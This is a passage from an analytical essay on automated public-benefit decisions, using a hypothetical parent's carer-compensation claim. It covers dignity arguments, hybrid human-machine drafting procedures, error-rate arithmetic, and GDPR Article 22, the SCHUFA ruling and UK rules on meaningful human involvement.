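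He disputes the assumption that a human decider shows more respect than a machine. An official who handles cases in bulk may treat people summarily or dislike them, and applicants have to reveal their weaknesses to a powerful stranger. Parent A might well rather upload a hospital statement than describe their exhaustion to someone who can refuse them money. That preference is not eccentric, though it would take surveys to find out how many people share it.

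Defenders of dignity can accept all of this. A program cannot despise Parent A, but not insulting someone is different from respecting them, and a program that ignores Parent A's argument does not show respect by being polite. People can also choose not to use a right. The European provision that Huq discusses, on its face, lets people opt out of automation, so someone who prefers the machine need not use that option.

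The argument about errors is harder to answer. Huq describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that every system makes some mistakes, that human reviewers would also overturn correct decisions, and that reviewing single cases takes time away from repairing the system. He proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

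In statistics, a model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies:

P(eligible | score = p) = p

Suppose that 100 families receive a score of 30 per cent and that 30 of them are eligible. The model is perfectly calibrated for this group. If the municipality refuses everyone who scores below 50 per cent, it refuses 30 eligible families. Huq means more than this by calibration, since he wants his right to cover due process, privacy and discrimination too, and he supports audits. But Parent A cannot learn from any fact about the system as a whole whether they are one of the 30. To find out, someone has to look at evidence that the score left out. Huq would answer that a better model could use that evidence, which may be true for next year's applicants. He also concedes that individual reviews can help reveal faults in the system, as Taylor's did.

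Huq similarly argues that machine decisions have reasons behind them because designers built their purposes into the system beforehand. But the designer has never heard of this daughter, and a designer's reasons concern applicants in general. General reasons are enough for applying an age limit, and Huq rightly observes that a human reviewer has nothing to add when the law lists the relevant facts exhaustively. He thinks review rarely helps with vague standards either, because even these turn into settled sub-rules after hundreds of cases. If so, the disagreement is only about the cases that the sub-rules do not fit, which are the ones for which the law gives officials discretion.

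Huq himself considers machine learning suitable for making predictions in large numbers of cases with plenty of past data, but allows that people may have a legitimate complaint if an algorithm decides a question of normative reasoning. Whether an illness is serious enough to justify public support is partly such a question. His argument is therefore strong against a right to a human in every decision, but much weaker against human judgment in Parent A's case.

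The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sides with Huq and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade, while Huq expects that what now seems dehumanising may strike the next generation as sensible. Even if they are right, public acceptance would not settle the moral question, partly because the technology may itself produce that acceptance. Re and Solow-Niederman argue that AI in the courts will encourage a shift from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, to "codified justice". A municipality could make the same change by replacing the word "serious" with a list of diagnoses, which is easier to automate. After some years, few people might remember that officials used to consider anything else.

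### Do bureaucracies already treat people as files?

The municipality treated Parent A as a case number long before it bought any software. The sociologist Max Weber compared a fully developed bureaucracy to a machine, and his ideal official carries out an order as if it matched his own convictions. On this view, automation only completes a depersonalization that began with paper files, and critics of machines are comparing them with an attentive official who seldom exists. Langford (2020) makes a more moderate version of the point and asks critics to rely on evidence and to weigh machine failure against human failure.

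Some of this impersonality is also good for people. If the caseworker is Parent A's neighbour, Parent A is better off when friendship and old quarrels do not influence the decision. Dignity therefore cannot require an official to show personal warmth.

Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that bad human decisions don't imply machines would be an improvement, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This warning is reasonable, but it leaves open what an official in a rule-bound office contributes.

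In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) agree that bureaucracies work by making officials more predictable, and they see AI, ideally, as continuing the process Weber described. But officials still have to use judgment, because no set of instructions covers every case. They interpret vague laws and reconcile conflicting orders, and they differ in their moral outlook. Drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, Schmitz and Bryson argue that these outlooks extend and correct one another, and that their variety makes it possible for someone to question an instruction or blow the whistle. An authority that replaces much of this judgment with AI may lose that variety of outlooks.

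In Parent A's municipality, one caseworker may notice exhausted parents and another may worry about public money. They argue over lunch about what "serious" means, and this improves the office's practice. But two families with the same illness may get different answers depending on who handles the file. Such differences between caseworkers help if colleagues talk to each other and an appeal board corrects the outliers. Otherwise the outcome depends on luck, and a family that loses out can complain of unequal treatment, which a consistent program would have avoided. Schmitz and Bryson make a conceptual argument and do not measure how much of this correction happens in real offices.

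### Does Parent A need a signature, a reader or a listener?

A signature shows who answers for the decision. Schmitz and Bryson explain that this person has to be human because accountability depends on penalties, and officials care about their jobs, promotions and freedom. They call an arrangement in which responsibility is lost an "ethics sink", and insist that such sinks result from how people design institutions and technology, so authorities can avoid them. A signature also satisfies role-reversibility in a formal sense, because the signer could one day be an applicant.

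Both the studied draft and the one-minute confirmation therefore formally pass this test. But Schmitz and Bryson want lines of accountability to be both clear and just, and they want the people who work with a system to be able to verify that it works correctly. A caseworker with one minute cannot do this, and it would be unfair to blame her alone for the model's mistake. Role-reversibility also achieves little if she only agrees with a number instead of judging the case, because the thought that she could be in Parent A's place has to occur to her while she is deciding.

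Individual justice requires someone to pay attention to the case, and so does the object formula when it is read as stressing participation. An official who studies the draft meets both requirements, because Parent A's description of the nights could then change the outcome. Confirming the draft in one minute meets neither, even though it produces the same lawful letter. Parent A would surely mind learning that nobody had read their account, even if they also learned that the refusal was correct. This suggests that the difference matters even when Parent A cannot see it.

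Parent A gets this attention in the human appeal only if they ask for it and the official decides the case afresh. Huq points out that European law does not make clear whether "meaningful" human review means reconsidering the merits or checking that the procedure was followed. An official who only confirmed that the program had run properly would not answer Parent A's argument.

Waldron's argument also requires contact with the person, because a caseworker who studies a file for an hour still cannot learn what nobody asked about. If the file in the studied draft had contained only the diagnosis and the hospital's prognosis, a diligent caseworker could have read all of it without hearing from Parent A. The contact can be in writing, with Parent A making an argument in a letter and the caseworker answering it in the decision. But people who write poorly, or who have not slept properly for weeks,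 may be able to explain themselves only in conversation. Of the three versions, the human appeal offers the most direct contact, but only to people who get as far as appealing.

Whether the offer is enough depends on how we see the applicant. If people have a good sense of their own interests, as Waldron puts it, respecting them could mean letting them decide whether an appeal is worth the effort. Ji (2026) gives reasons to doubt this in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. Ji argues that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional using the system, when the more important question is whether the person being judged can still understand, question and reshape the judgment. Ji also argues that a system can appear to offer people a choice while weakening their ability to make one, and that disadvantaged people are least able to bear the consequences.

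Ji writes about decisions that change the course of a life, and giving up work to care for a child can be one. After weeks of broken nights, Parent A receives a fluent refusal, assumes that someone has considered everything, and goes back to work. The municipality records this as a choice not to appeal. The danger exists even when everyone at the municipality acts in good faith, though Ji's argument is philosophical and includes no figures on how often such cases occur.

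Ji also sees a limit in the common remedy of telling people what they would have to change to get a different result, because it takes the target for granted. If the municipality tells Parent A that a prognosis of one year would have been enough, it helps them meet its definition of a serious illness but gives them no way to dispute that definition. For the human appeal to treat Parent A as Waldron describes, the municipality would have to disclose in the letter that no official has yet looked at the case, and the official who hears the appeal would have to be free to reconsider what "serious" means as well as the medical facts. Even then, Parent A would be heard only after the refusal, when the household may already have lost the income.

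## How could a hybrid procedure be built to keep the human standard?

An authority can have an official judge each case before any refusal, so that Parent A does not have to appeal to reach a person. Olsen and colleagues propose two procedures for this. In both, a machine-learning system only writes drafts, and a senior official, such as a head of office, finalises and signs every decision. In the first, called a split caseload, either the system or a caseworker drafts each decision. In the second, called the administrative Turing test, the system and a caseworker each write a draft for every case.

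The system imitates how caseworkers handle a new application, which is to look up earlier decisions on similar facts and take guidance from them. It finds similar decisions in the authority's database and reuses their wording for the new case. Olsen and colleagues point out that this requires a large database of decisions that still count as good precedent.

### Splitting the caseload

The split caseload works as follows:

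1. The authority assigns each new case at random to the system or to a team of caseworkers.
2. The system and the caseworkers each draft the decisions in their own cases.
3. The senior official receives all the drafts, corrects them where necessary and signs the decisions.
4. The authority puts the signed decisions from both groups into one pool and regularly retrains the system on it.

Random assignment makes the two groups of cases alike on average. Suppose the signed decisions grant 40 per cent of applications in the caseworkers' group and 30 per cent in the system's. If the groups are large, the difference almost certainly comes from the drafts. It also suggests that the senior official corrects too little, because thorough correction would have made the two rates similar. Olsen and colleagues expect comparisons between human and machine drafts to help uncover rubber-stamping, and random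 assignment is one way to make them.

For Parent A, though, the random draw may determine whether the household gets the money. Two caseworkers can also disagree about the same illness, but here the authority itself creates the difference. That is hard to defend unless the authority regularly compares the groups and acts on what it finds.

### How retraining can freeze the law

Olsen and colleagues propose that caseworkers continue to draft decisions because administrative practice changes even when the statute does not. Officials notice social and economic change, policy signals and shifts in resources, but a system that learns only from earlier decisions can miss these because they may not appear there.

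Suppose doctors begin to diagnose a new condition in children, an exhaustion that follows glandular fever and can last for years. Hospitals had previously described these children as slow to recover, and the municipality had refused their parents' applications. Parent A's daughter is still ill in the autumn and receives the new diagnosis. The statute, which has not changed, covers a "serious, chronic or long-term illness", and she now appears to have one.

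If the municipality never retrains its system, the closest matches in the training data will always be the old glandular fever cases, so the system will still draft a refusal in five years' time.

Retraining does not help if nearly all the new decisions began as machine drafts. Suppose 100 families with the new diagnosis apply each year and 80 of them qualify. The senior official starts from a drafted refusal every time and turns only five a year into grants. After three years, the pool contains 15 grants and 285 new refusals that repeat the system's own drafts, so the next version will be trained on data in which the condition hardly ever qualifies.

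With a split caseload, caseworkers would draft 50 of the 100 decisions. If they recognise the condition and the senior official signs 40 grants from their group each year, the pool gains 120 grants in three years from that group alone, which the system can learn from. The senior official may also notice that caseworkers draft grants in the kind of case where the system drafts refusals, and start correcting the system's drafts.

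This only works while the caseworkers think for themselves. They search the same archive for precedents, and as it fills with decisions that began as machine drafts, their own drafts may come to resemble the system's. Newer language models change the problem somewhat, because a municipality can give them the latest medical guidance along with the file. But somebody still has to notice that the guidance matters and decide that it changes the municipality's practice.

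### The administrative Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of whether a machine can think. A judge types questions to a person and a computer in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell from the answers which is which. In the administrative version, the senior official reads two drafts and asks no questions:

1. A caseworker and the system receive the same file, and each drafts a decision.
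2. The senior official receives both drafts without knowing who or what wrote them.
3. The official picks the draft that decides the case more convincingly and explains it better to the citizen, then finalises and signs it.
4. The signed decision joins the data from which the system learns.

Slosser, Olsen and the computer scientist Thomas Hildebrandt restate the idea in Verfassungsblog's *Thoughts on the Black Box* (2022) and call its special ingredient "author blindness". Without it, officials who know that a machine wrote a draft could reject a good one out of distrust or accept a bad one because machines impress them too much.

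Choosing between two drafts has a legal advantage over confirming a score in one minute. The letter meets the Danish requirement of truthful reasons if the senior official checks both sets of reasons against the file and signs the set that convinces her, but not if she is convinced by the prose and never checks the reasons.

Olsen and colleagues describe the pass mark in two ways. They write that the authority should allow machine decisions only when a human cannot immediately tell them from human ones, but in their procedure the official picks the more convincing draft. An official might recognise the machine's draft by its polish and still prefer it, or fail to recognise it and prefer the caseworker's. Parent A has no interest in whether the letter sounds human, so the official's preference is the more useful result. The ability to recognise a draft mainly shows whether the official was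 blind to which draft was the machine's.

A choice between two drafts also shows only which one the official thinks is better. The Verfassungsblog article concedes that using today's explanations as the standard may entrench authorities' reluctance to go into detail. It describes a typical refusal as some boilerplate on the rules and a vague statement that the applicant's information did not fit the criteria. If both drafts look like that, the official still has to choose one. The official therefore needs the option of rejecting both, and a list of what the law requires in the letter.

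### An invented trial with 400 cases

Suppose a municipality runs the administrative Turing test on 400 cases and the senior official chooses the machine's draft in 230 of them, or 57.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which shows how far chance might have shifted the result, is about 53 to 62 per cent. The whole interval is above 50 per cent, so the official probably does prefer the machine's drafts.

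Now suppose that 8 per cent of the machine's drafts and 5 per cent of the caseworkers' contain a legal error that the official does not notice. Because she does not notice the errors, assume that they have no influence on her choice. The share of signed decisions that are wrong is then:

(0.575 × 8%) + (0.425 × 5%) ≈ 6.7%

If caseworkers had drafted everything, 5 per cent of decisions would have been wrong. By using the drafts its own expert preferred, the municipality has therefore issued about 27 wrong decisions instead of 20. If only 3 per cent of the machine's drafts had contained a hidden error, the same 230 wins would have reduced the share of wrong decisions to about 3.9 per cent. The same win rate can thus accompany either more wrong decisions or fewer, because it measures how persuasive the drafts are, and measures how correct they are only insofar as the official detects their errors.

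To find the hidden errors, the municipality would need other lawyers to re-examine the drafts. Even if they re-examined all 800 (400 pairs) and found 32 errors in the machine's drafts and 20 in the caseworkers', the difference could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to more than 6 percentage points. The municipality would need roughly 1,050 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size. A trial large enough to show which drafts an official prefers can therefore be too small to show which are safer.

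If the errors occur independently, both drafts in a pair are flawed in only 0.4 per cent of cases, so a flawed draft is nearly always paired with a sound one. An official who compares the provisions, facts and outcomes in the two drafts might catch errors that she would miss by asking which reads better. In practice the errors probably overlap, because the system learned from the same office's decisions.

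### Do experts choose the better text?

Slosser and Olsen acknowledge the danger of relying too much on persuasive but false explanations. Research on legal text gives reasons for both confidence and alarm.

The closest published experiment to the administrative Turing test probably comes from law teaching. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked 16 American professors of contract law to write short answers to questions that students might ask in office hours. Two Google systems answered the same questions. The professors judged 2,918 anonymous pairs of answers and preferred the machine's answer about 75 per cent of the time. They flagged 3.5 per cent of the machine answers as likely to harm a student's learning, compared with 12.1 per cent of their colleagues' answers.

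But the machines' win rate depended heavily on which professor they were compared with. The most successful professor won about half of the comparisons with the machines, and the least successful won 3 per cent. A municipality that tested its system against trainees could report an impressive result that it would not get against its best caseworkers. Longer answers also won more often, although differences in style explained only part of the machines' lead. The professors' warnings about harmful answers have the same limitation as a senior official's choice, because the professors could flag only problems they noticed.

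Experts can at first miss legal errors in a judgment written by a language model. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports how three models performed on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on an unseen case, and the exam's official jury marked it. The pass mark was 50 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 37, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8. All three received zero points for their use of legal provisions, and some of the provisions they cited did not exist. Yet GPT-4.1's text looked almost professional, and even the jury initially had the impression that the judgments were legally valid, discovering the faults only on closer reading.

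This matters for the proposal because Olsen and colleagues list procurement complaints among the cases that suit it. A head of office with a pile of drafts has less time to read each one closely than an exam jury. However, the written exam consisted of a single case, the jury did not compare the models' judgments blind with human ones, and the models date from the first half of 2025. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but the exam does not show how many of the remaining errors a hurried official would catch.

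Letting another model choose between the drafts would save the senior official's time, but it might miss serious legal errors. Karp and colleagues tried something similar by giving GPT-4o the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. It awarded the three failed judgments between 85 and 90 points, including 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, where the jury had given zero. Salinas and colleagues had more success with a model as judge, and its choices matched those of the majority of their professors well. But its task was to predict which short answer experts would prefer, which is easier than finding an invented provision in a judgment.

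### Can readers tell who wrote a draft?

The authority can hide the author's name, but the official may still recognise the style. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people without legal training distinguished a model's legal advice from a lawyer's more often than chance. But when participants did not know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyer's.

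Other readers were worse at recognizing machine-written text. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), a human expert and several models each drafted a complaint for a customer who got food poisoning from an insect in a restaurant drink. Evaluators took the draft by Anthropic's Claude 3 for human work as often as the expert's draft, and the draft by Meta's older Llama 2 least often.

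In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 readers judged whether plans for managing research data, which are formal but not legal documents, were written by a human or a machine. Only 3 recognised a GPT model's plan as machine-written, while 14 recognised a human plan as human, so readers took the GPT plan for human work more often than they did the human plan. However, 15 recognised a Llama model's plan as machine-written. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) reports a reversal similar to the GPT result in general Turing tests.

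Readers' success evidently depends on the model and the type of text, and 21 people are a small sample. None of these experiments involved a head of office reading drafts from her own staff, whose favourite phrases she may recognise. A municipality could check for this by asking her to guess who wrote each draft. If she could not tell, she would usually be right between 180 and 220 times in 400 pairs. A much higher number would mean that the test was not blind.

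### Starting from somebody else's draft

An official who decides a case from the file has to work out what the question is, but one who starts from a draft is more likely to ask whether the draft is acceptable. The draft's choice of facts and description of the dispute have already narrowed her view. The Polish jury found that GPT-4.1 had constructed a legal problem that the case did not contain. A reader who started from that judgment might have spent her time checking whether it solved the problem correctly.

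Two drafts reduce this danger when they disagree. If one draft describes the daughter's condition as ordinary glandular fever and the other as a long-term illness, the senior official can see that there is something to decide. With a split caseload, she gets no such warning because she sees only one draft per case.

Neither procedure helps when both drafters overlook the same thing. The caseworker and the system work from the same file, and if nobody asked Parent A about the nights, neither draft will mention them. As a simple precaution, the senior official could read the file first in some of the cases and write down a provisional view before opening the drafts, although this takes time.

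### The price of a second draft

If a caseworker drafts every decision, the machine's draft saves no time and gives the senior official more to read. The figures below are invented and describe an office with 4,000 cases a year, where a caseworker takes 90 minutes to write a draft and the senior official takes 15 minutes to check one.

| Arrangement | Staff hours a year | Cases with a human draft |
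|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers draft everything | 7,000 | 100% |
| Administrative Turing test in every case | 8,000 | 100% |
| Split caseload, half to the system | 4,000 | 50% |
| Administrative Turing test in a tenth of cases, machine drafts in the rest | 1,700 | 10% |

An authority could answer the objection about staff time by running the administrative Turing test only on a random sample of cases. Olsen and colleagues allow an authority to combine their procedures, and a sample would show whether the official still prefers the system's drafts as circumstances change. But almost all the time saved would come from officials writing fewer drafts, and those drafts keep the law from freezing. The arrangement that saves the most time therefore also carries the greatest risk of freezing the law.

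The saving also depends on checking each machine draft in 15 minutes. If a proper check, including whether every provision exists, takes 45 minutes, the last arrangement takes 3,700 hours instead of 1,700. At 400 pairs a year, the office would need more than two and a half years to collect the 1,050 pairs needed for a reliable comparison of error rates. By then it would have retrained the system several times, and the early pairs would reflect a version no longer in use.

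### Blind officials and informed citizens

Olsen and colleagues accept that if drafting is anonymous, Parent A may not know how the municipality produced the decision. They consider this tolerable because Parent A can still challenge the legal reasons. Galetta and Hofmann, by contrast, want the letter to disclose the system.

The senior official also has to know which errors to look for. A tired caseworker may misread a date, while a language model may cite a provision that does not exist. If she does not know which draft came from the machine, she has to check both for both kinds of error, and she can learn little about the system's weaknesses from her daily work. If the law requires the person who oversees a system to understand its limits, that duty is hard to fulfil when she never learns which drafts the machine wrote.

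The conflict is much smaller if the blindness is temporary. The official could choose a draft, record why, and only then learn who wrote it. She could then check for the errors typical of that author, correct the text or change her mind, and sign. The authority would keep her first choice for the comparison, and could truthfully tell Parent A in the letter what part the system had played. This would not remove every difficulty, since the Verfassungsblog article acknowledges that people may trust an explanation less if it comes from a machine, even when the wording is identical.

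### Which cases qualify?

Olsen and colleagues limit their proposal to fields in which officials decide many similar cases on paper and follow earlier decisions. Besides procurement complaints, they mention land use, consumer complaints, competition law and applications for certain benefits. On Verfassungsblog, they add that explanation may not work the same way in harder cases.

This limit answers many objections, including that Parent A may be able to explain the situation only in conversation. But it applies to types of case, and a hard case can turn up within an easy type. When the first child with the new diagnosis applies, the file looks like another glandular fever case. The authority would need a way to remove such files from routine processing, for instance whenever an applicant disputes the meaning of the statute or the medical records contain a diagnosis missing from the training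 data.

### No trial yet

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of either procedure in a public authority. The research project most likely to produce one is LEXplain, which involves Danish and Norwegian lawyers and computer scientists. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Explainability requirements for AI used in legal decision-making (LEXplain)*, Olsen leads it, Hildebrandt is one of two co-leaders, and the Research Council of Norway funds it from 2025 to 2028.

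LEXplain works with tax and social authorities in both countries. The University of Bergen's *About LEXplain* describes plans to interview caseworkers about how they meet the duty to give reasons, and to build a prototype from language models, coded legal knowledge and a database of earlier cases. It does not mention the split caseload or the administrative Turing test. It also describes the duty as requiring an effort to understand the citizen's situation. A convincing letter does not meet that requirement by itself, and a blind choice between two texts cannot show that anyone made the effort.

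The project's public pages show no findings so far. Olsen presented a first draft paper at a workshop described in the University of Bergen's *LEXplain kick-off in Paris*. The university's *LEXplain Explained* covers a later conference, where speakers discussed how to identify "similar" cases that an authority must treat alike. This is the step at which a system would confuse the new illness with the old one. The university's *Activities in LEXplain* lists nothing under its publications heading, though such lists are often out of date.

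Hildebrandt has also worked on a different safeguard in a separate Danish project, which he and his colleagues describe in *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026). The language model only translates between the citizen's words and a rule-based program. The program determines what the law requires next, so the model draws no legal conclusions. The rules form a graph in which each box is a step in a case and the arrows show which steps must come first and which create an obligation.

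Their example is a Danish guideline on study grants for students with disabilities. If a caseworker asks for more medical information, the graph requires her to set a deadline. If the applicant asks for an extension, she must decide on the deadline again. If the applicant does nothing, the agency decides the case using the information it has, which often means a rejection. The guideline explains this on page 14 of 21, where applicants could easily miss it, but a program that follows the graph could warn them at the right moment.

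Chalkidis and colleagues argue that a municipality or caseworker cannot reasonably answer for a chatbot's statement unless valid legal reasoning supports it. This requirement is stricter than the administrative Turing test, which an opaque system can pass if its draft convinces the official. But their running prototype covers only old Covid-19 guidance, and the work on study grants continues. The method also suits deadlines better than judgments. A graph can ensure that Parent A has the chance to submit a new hospital statement, but an official still has to decide whether the illness it describes is serious.

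## When does the law require a human, and what counts as one?

European law comes closest to requiring such an official in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of compensation has legal effects, so the article would protect Parent A if no human had decided the case. The word "solely" means that the article does not apply if an official makes the decision and uses a machine only for help.

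A solely automated decision is still lawful in three situations:

- It is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A municipality deciding on a benefit will normally need the authority of a law, because it has no contract with Parent A and consent means little when the person asked needs the authority's money. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, including health data. An authority can base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases. Parent A's case depends on a hospital statement, so the municipality would have to meet these conditions too.

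Even when a machine may decide alone, people can ask a human to reconsider the decision afterwards. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let them obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions that a law authorises, the article mentions only "suitable measures", but the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has held that these must include at least the same three rights. A statute could therefore permit the human appeal, in which an official looks at Parent A's case only after a program has refused it, but not a refusal that Parent A could not ask a human to reconsider.

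That holding comes from the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, which was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22. The Court also settled that the article is a prohibition, which an organisation breaks even if nobody objects. Huq had noted that, on its face, the article lets people opt out of automation.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent. It described its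 method in broad terms but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret, and added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

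The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly to include the result of a calculation, and no one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. To assess the score's effects, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score was too low. They concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

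They also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank might owe her that explanation, but would generally not have the information to give it. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by having one calculate the score and another make the decision.

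Under the judgment, a company in SCHUFA's position can still produce credit scores, but only if one of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the relevant German statute was good enough, because it regulated how a score is used but not how it is produced.

### Officials who nearly always follow a score

Suppose a municipality's officials refuse nearly every application with a low score. On a broad reading of the judgment, the score then counts as the decision even though an official signs it, just as SCHUFA's score did even though the bank made its own decision. The municipality would need a law that authorises automated decisions, and would have to give Parent A meaningful information about the model's logic on request.

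Lawyers who prefer a narrow reading can point out that the argument about the gap concerns a case with "three stakeholders". A municipality that runs its own model both calculates the score and decides the application, so Parent A can ask it about both. A court would not need to treat the score as a separate decision, because it could examine what the official did. The CJEU also took "draws strongly" and the finding about "almost all cases" from the Wiesbaden court, so it did not have to decide how often a recipient must follow a score, or what a bank employee would have to do for the refusal to count as human. Boardman and Lölfing's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* summarises the ruling in terms of its facts, which involved a credit agency that produces scores and lenders that rely heavily on them.

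The narrow reading is convincing when one authority does everything, but much less so when a national agency scores applicants and a municipality decides. That arrangement recreates the gap, and according to the Verfassungsblog article, the ruling will probably matter whenever one body, public or private, uses another's score. Under the narrow reading, Article 22 can still apply to a single authority, but this depends on what the official did rather than on how much influence the score had. If the official's confirmation is only a formality, the decision is still based solely on automated processing.

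Both readings are hard to apply in advance. The same score can be a decision when one recipient treats it as conclusive and only information when another weighs it with other evidence. The Verfassungsblog article points out that the organisation producing the score has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how recipients will use the score. Officials in a municipality may also begin by treating a score as one factor among several and, after a year of heavy caseloads, hardly look at anything else. The legal position might then change even though the program and the written procedure stayed the same.

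### A proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify the EU's digital laws. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the change would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Companies could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

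The member states negotiate their response in the Council of the EU. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise text dropped the amendment. But by June 2026, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) again contained a recital (an explanatory passage) on Article 22. The recital refers to a right not to be subject to automated decisions, which is closer to current law, but it appears to keep the Commission's point about contracts.

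The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 remains unchanged until the negotiations conclude.

The dispute about contracts would make little difference to Parent A, because the municipality decides under a statute. The change from prohibition to permission could matter more. The CJEU treated Article 22 as a prohibition when it read "decision" broadly in SCHUFA. A court that treated the article as a permission might be less inclined to read the word so broadly.

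### The UK test: what did the human do?

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22, after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with new provisions, which have applied since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The EU article has no such definition. The UK definition depends on what the official did, so an authority cannot defend itself just by showing that an employee clicked "confirm".

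The Act also changes the default by generally allowing organisations to make solely automated decisions, as long as they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. For a public authority, this usually means that the law must require or authorise the decision and that a recognised ground of substantial public interest must apply. Because the case involves a hospital statement, a British Parent A would have much the same protection as one in the EU. Someone refused a parking permit by a program would have less, since the council would have to provide the safeguards but would not need a law authorising automation.

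The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, explained what it expects of the human in draft guidance dated 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). ADM stands for automated decision-making. The human should:

- assess and review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
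- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the human should apply it in every case. The ICO considers spot checks insufficient, because the decisions that nobody checked had no human involvement. The human must review the decision before the organisation applies it to the person. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement. The organisation should keep a record of what the human did.

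In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful human involvement, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker for lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. In another example, a bank's profiling system sets credit limits, and an employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO does not count this as meaningful involvement, and the human appeal in Parent A's case works in the same way.

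Authority and training come with the job, so a municipality can document them once for all its caseworkers. But it can only establish file by file whether a caseworker considered the relevant data. Job descriptions and training certificates are therefore evidence that caseworkers could have judged a case, but not that they did. The criteria set no minimum time and no minimum share of overrides, which is sensible because officials should rarely override a good system in easy cases.

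The draft is less convincing on simple rules. The ICO does not regard a system as making a decision when it only applies a rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, a law firm's summary, confirms that such systems fall outside the provisions. This works for an age limit. But suppose a municipality replaces the word "serious" with a fixed list of diagnoses. The program then also applies a rule that humans wrote, and Parent A could lose the safeguards because the rule is crude. The ICO probably does not intend this, since it gives the automatic assessment of a social security claim as an example of a solely automated decision. But the system in that example profiles the claimant, so the position of a rule engine like Avola, which applies many rules to one household, is uncertain.

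The ICO (2026) opened its consultation on the draft on 31 March, and it closed on 29 May. No final guidance appears to have followed by October 2026, so the criteria could still change. The basic requirement probably won't, since Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that earlier guidance already required human involvement to be active and not tokenistic. Even with that requirement in place, the ICO (2026) refers in a draft impact assessment to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

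### 98 confirmations out of 100

An official at Parent A's municipality receives 100 applications, each with a score and a proposed outcome. She spends two minutes on each and confirms 98 of the proposed outcomes.

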